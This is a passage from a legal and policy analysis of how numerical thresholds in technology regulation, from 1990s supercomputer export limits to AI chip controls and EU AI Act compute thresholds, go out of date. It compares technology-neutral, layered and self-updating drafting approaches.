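| Rule | What it fixed | Who could revise it | How long it lasted | What ended or strained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer licence limit, 1992 | Speed in MTOPS, starting at 195 | Executive branch | Seven increases by 2002; new metric in 2006 | Faster chips, clusters, and a formula that ranked machines badly |
| Notice level in the 1998 defence act | 2,000 MTOPS | President, after a 180-day wait | 26 months | Faster mass-market chips |
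| Adjusted peak performance, 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Executive branch, working with the Wassenaar partners | Under four years before the partners agreed to raise it | Faster machines |
| AI chip limit, October 2022 | 4,800, with links of 600 GB/s | Bureau of Industry and Security | 13 months | A800 and H800 |
| AI chip limit, November 2023 | TPP and performance density | Bureau of Industry and Security | Still in force, with a separate H20 requirement after 17 months | Value of memory bandwidth |
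| Biden's order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 per second | Commerce Secretary | Under 15 months | New president |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Countries' TPP quotas to the end of 2027 | Bureau of Industry and Security | Never enforced | New administration |
| EU AI Act, largest models | 10^25 operations | Commission, by delegated act | Unchanged since June 2024 | More models above it, and more capable models below it |
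| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Start date of August 2026 | Parliament and Council | Postponed in July 2026 | Technical standards not ready |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | State legislature | In force since January 2026 | Incident duty that may not cover the Hugging Face attack |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audits from 2028 | State legislature | Not yet in application | No accepted standards for AI audits |

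Four causes account for most of the entries in the last column: a numerical threshold became outdated, a metric stopped measuring the right thing, supporting standards weren't ready, or a new government withdrew the rule. Some rules had more than one of these problems. For example, the MTOPS controls first had outdated thresholds, and officials later stopped trusting the metric itself.

Technology-neutral wording contains no number that can go out of date, but it would not have kept the supercomputer controls from reaching ordinary desktop computers. Suppose the law had required a licence for any computer "of significant use in designing nuclear weapons". The Energy Department's study put that level at 10,000 MTOPS for Chinese designers, and by 2004 the fastest ordinary desktop computers reached about 12,000. The wording would still have matched its purpose, but exporters would have needed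 a licence to sell those desktops.

Friedman (2001), in *Does Technology Require New Law?*, helps to explain this by identifying three ways new technology can affect law. It can change how much a law costs to break and to enforce, remove the facts that justified the law, or make the law's categories obsolete or even meaningless. Officials raised the MTOPS limit largely because enforcement had become too difficult, although the military reasons for the limit remained. A more general description of the dangerous computers wouldn't have made them any easier to control.

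The AI Act's technology-neutral test compares a model with the most advanced ones. If the Commission relied on that test alone, it would avoid using an outdated number, but a dangerous model could stop meeting the test simply because other companies had built better ones.

Neutral wording would have helped more where the rule used the wrong metric. A control on "chips useful for training large AI models" would clearly have covered the H800, but it might have missed the H20, whose strength was inference. To cover it, officials would have had to write something like "chips useful for AI", which would include many gaming and laptop processors.

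A law that names no technology can still rest on assumptions that a new technology makes wrong, as disability law shows. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people with an impairment that "limits" a major life activity, and names no medical technique. Genetic tests then let employers learn that a healthy person might become ill later. Bennett Moses explains that the Supreme Court's reading of the present-tense "limits" seemed to leave such people unprotected. Congress had assumed that discrimination would be based on conditions people already had, just as the drafters of Biden's order assumed that a cluster would be in one data centre.

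Technology-neutral drafting tends to worsen the problem of laws relying on standards that aren't ready. Illinois legislators could require audits that follow "best practices" without settling what those practices were. If they had tried to write the audit procedure into the law, they would have found out in 2026 how little agreement there was. The EU's high-risk duties, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, similarly depend on technical standards that European standards bodies were late in writing.

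The Commission first proposed to start those duties once it had confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as final deadlines. Parliament and the Council preferred to use those dates as fixed start dates. Waiting for the standards would have kept companies from having to follow a rule that nobody could yet apply. It would also have given some companies a reason to delay the standards, which companies help to write. The final deadlines would have limited that problem but not removed it.

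No wording would have saved Biden's order or the AI Diffusion rule after a change of government, because a new administration can cancel an order or regulation far more easily than it can repeal a statute. Technology-neutral wording may also make a reversal easier to hide. A government has to publish the change if it raises a rule's threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, but it can change its interpretation of "dangerous" or "reliable" much more quietly. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security has adopted a new reading of its 2023 wording, which it now says always covered rented chips.

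California's incident definition doesn't fit any of the four causes. It names no technology and contains no technical measure that could go out of date. Legislators clearly expected that developers might lose control of a model, because they mentioned it, but they required a death or injury before most incidents counted. Bennett Moses distinguishes laws that new technology has overtaken from laws that were unclear or badly aimed from the start, and California's definition belongs in the second group. The death or injury requirement may have been a deliberate compromise with the industry, but it didn't result from a failure to predict AI capabilities.

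### A duty in the statute, a number in the rules

In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Koops, a law professor at Tilburg University, looked for a middle position between technology-neutral and specified rules. He examined electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices in cybercrime, and concluded that legislation should be abstract enough to last, as long as it still gives people enough legal certainty. The right level of abstraction depends on the law's goal, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. His suggestions include general wording, a mix of abstract and concrete rules with periodic evaluation, and legislation on several levels.

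Rules on AI compute could be divided into three levels. The statute would contain the duty and its purpose, for example that developers must test any model that might help someone carry out a major cyberattack. Secondary rules, which an agency can change without a new law, would set the compute threshold for testing. Guidance would explain how to count compute, including what to do about synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

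The EU comes closest to this design, although its number is in the statute, which gives the Commission the power to change it. Experience so far suggests that it matters a great deal whether a number is set in guidelines or in the statute. The Commission raised the indicative figure in its draft guidelines tenfold within months, but it has never used its power to change the 10^25 threshold in the Act.

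The statute also has to give the lower levels a clear aim. After three years, an EU threshold that kept pace with the largest training runs would differ by a factor of more than three thousand from one that kept pace with capability. An agency told only to reflect "the state of the art" can defend almost any number between the two, including the current one. Legislators are better placed to choose the aim than to calculate the number, because the aim depends on which risks and costs the public should accept.

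Bennett Moses argues that only a whole legal system can be technology-neutral, with courts, agencies and law reform bodies correcting statutes as technology changes, and that better drafting alone is not enough. For instance, a rule of evidence that required the original entry made no sense once businesses kept their records on computers, because the machine kept overwriting it. Many American courts adapted the rule and admitted printouts. Courts can do this when cases reach them regularly, but few disputes about frontier AI have reached a court, so for now most of the correcting falls to agencies.

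### What the layers cost

Developers have less certainty when officials can change a threshold or a counting method. Suppose a developer has used 9 × 10^24 operations on a model and another 2 × 10^24 on reward models, which the Commission currently excludes from the count. If new guidance included them, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25 and the model would pass the threshold without further training. Regulators can reduce this problem by applying a change only to training runs that start after a certain date. They would then need to track which version of the rules applied to each model.

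Every revision is also an opportunity for lobbying. Companies know how much they would gain from a higher threshold, while the benefit of a lower one is spread over the whole public. The 2002 increase in the supercomputer limit began with a request from the industry. Putting a number in a statute doesn't prevent lobbying, as New York's experience with its revenue test shows, but it gives lobbyists fewer chances to try again. Publishing the data behind each decision would help outsiders catch errors like those GAO found in the case for the 2002 increase.

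The design depends on officials who can tell when a number or metric has failed. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, but checking their work takes expertise too. An agency without people who understand reinforcement learning will probably accept the industry's account of how to count it, or leave the guidance unchanged.

The US Constitution limits what Congress can delegate to agencies. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but in practice this test is lenient. In 2001 the Court upheld the part of the Clean Air Act that tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy programme under the same test. A law letting an agency set a compute threshold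 to identify models capable of specified harms would very likely meet this test.

Two newer lines of cases matter more. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Court named in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Raising a reporting threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is unlikely to count as such a decision, but using an old, general statute to license AI models might. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This makes a neutral phrase such as "reliable verification" riskier than it used to be, because a court may decide for itself what it means. The Court also said that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, within limits, so the layered design is still available in American law if Congress states which terms and numbers the agency may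 define.

Congress can't copy the EU's main check on delegated acts either, which is an objection by Parliament or the Council. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by vote. To cancel one, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. This may be one reason Congress required a report and a 180-day wait in the 1998 defence act, which gave members time to pass a law against a change they disliked.

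### Formulas, reviews and expiry dates

The power to revise a threshold is of little use if officials never use it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a mechanism for updating it, and Sastry and colleagues list periodic review of the controlled technology among their safeguards for compute policy. Neither recommendation covers what should happen if officials fail to act.

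An automatic formula changes the number unless someone stops it. Formulas work best when a trusted body already publishes the figure they depend on. Legislators could easily link the $500 million revenue test to inflation, because the government measures inflation every month. No official body measures algorithmic efficiency, so a formula for compute would have to include a guess.

A threshold that changes by a formula could work better than a fixed one, even if the formula rests on a poor guess about how fast algorithms will improve. Suppose a law's formula cut the threshold to a third of its previous value every year to keep it at the same level of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* includes one estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, after three years the formula's threshold would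 be 1.7 times too low, while a fixed threshold would be 16 times too high. If efficiency improved sixfold a year instead, the formula's threshold would be 8 times too high and the fixed one 216 times too high. The formula stays closer to the intended level of capability whenever efficiency improves by more than about 1.7-fold a year, and all the estimates for language models considered for the EU threshold are higher than that.

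Within three years, however, the threshold would cover runs that a university could afford, so such a formula would be practical only for a very light duty, such as a one-page notice. Changes written in advance also preserve drafting mistakes, such as the missing figure for 2028 in the US rule for chip factories.

Scheduled reviews allow for judgement and new evidence, but an agency can miss the date or do the review badly. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air quality limits every five years. The EPA has often been late, and environmental groups have sued to make it finish. This is slow, but it is still an advantage over Article 51 of the AI Act, which sets no deadline for anyone to enforce. California's yearly review has a date but leads only to advice. A stronger duty would require the agency to decide by a fixed date whether to raise, lower or keep the compute threshold,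 and to publish its reasons, even for keeping it.

An expiry date puts the most pressure on officials, because the rule ends unless they renew it, but it can still fail to make them act. The Export Administration Act, the statute behind the supercomputer controls, had an expiry date meant to make Congress reconsider the law. The act lapsed in August 2001, and Congress didn't pass a permanent replacement until 2018. In the meantime, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. For AI, an expiry date on a duty to test models would give developers a reason to obstruct its renewal, since the duty would end if Congress did nothing.

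Lawmakers could let a compute threshold expire while keeping the duty attached to it. For example, a threshold of 10^25 operations might fall automatically to 3 × 10^24 if an agency hadn't confirmed or replaced it within two years. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish its review on time, because delay would bring more of their models under the rules. Under both SB 1047 and Biden's order, the existing threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in place if officials did nothing, so nobody would have lost anything by waiting.
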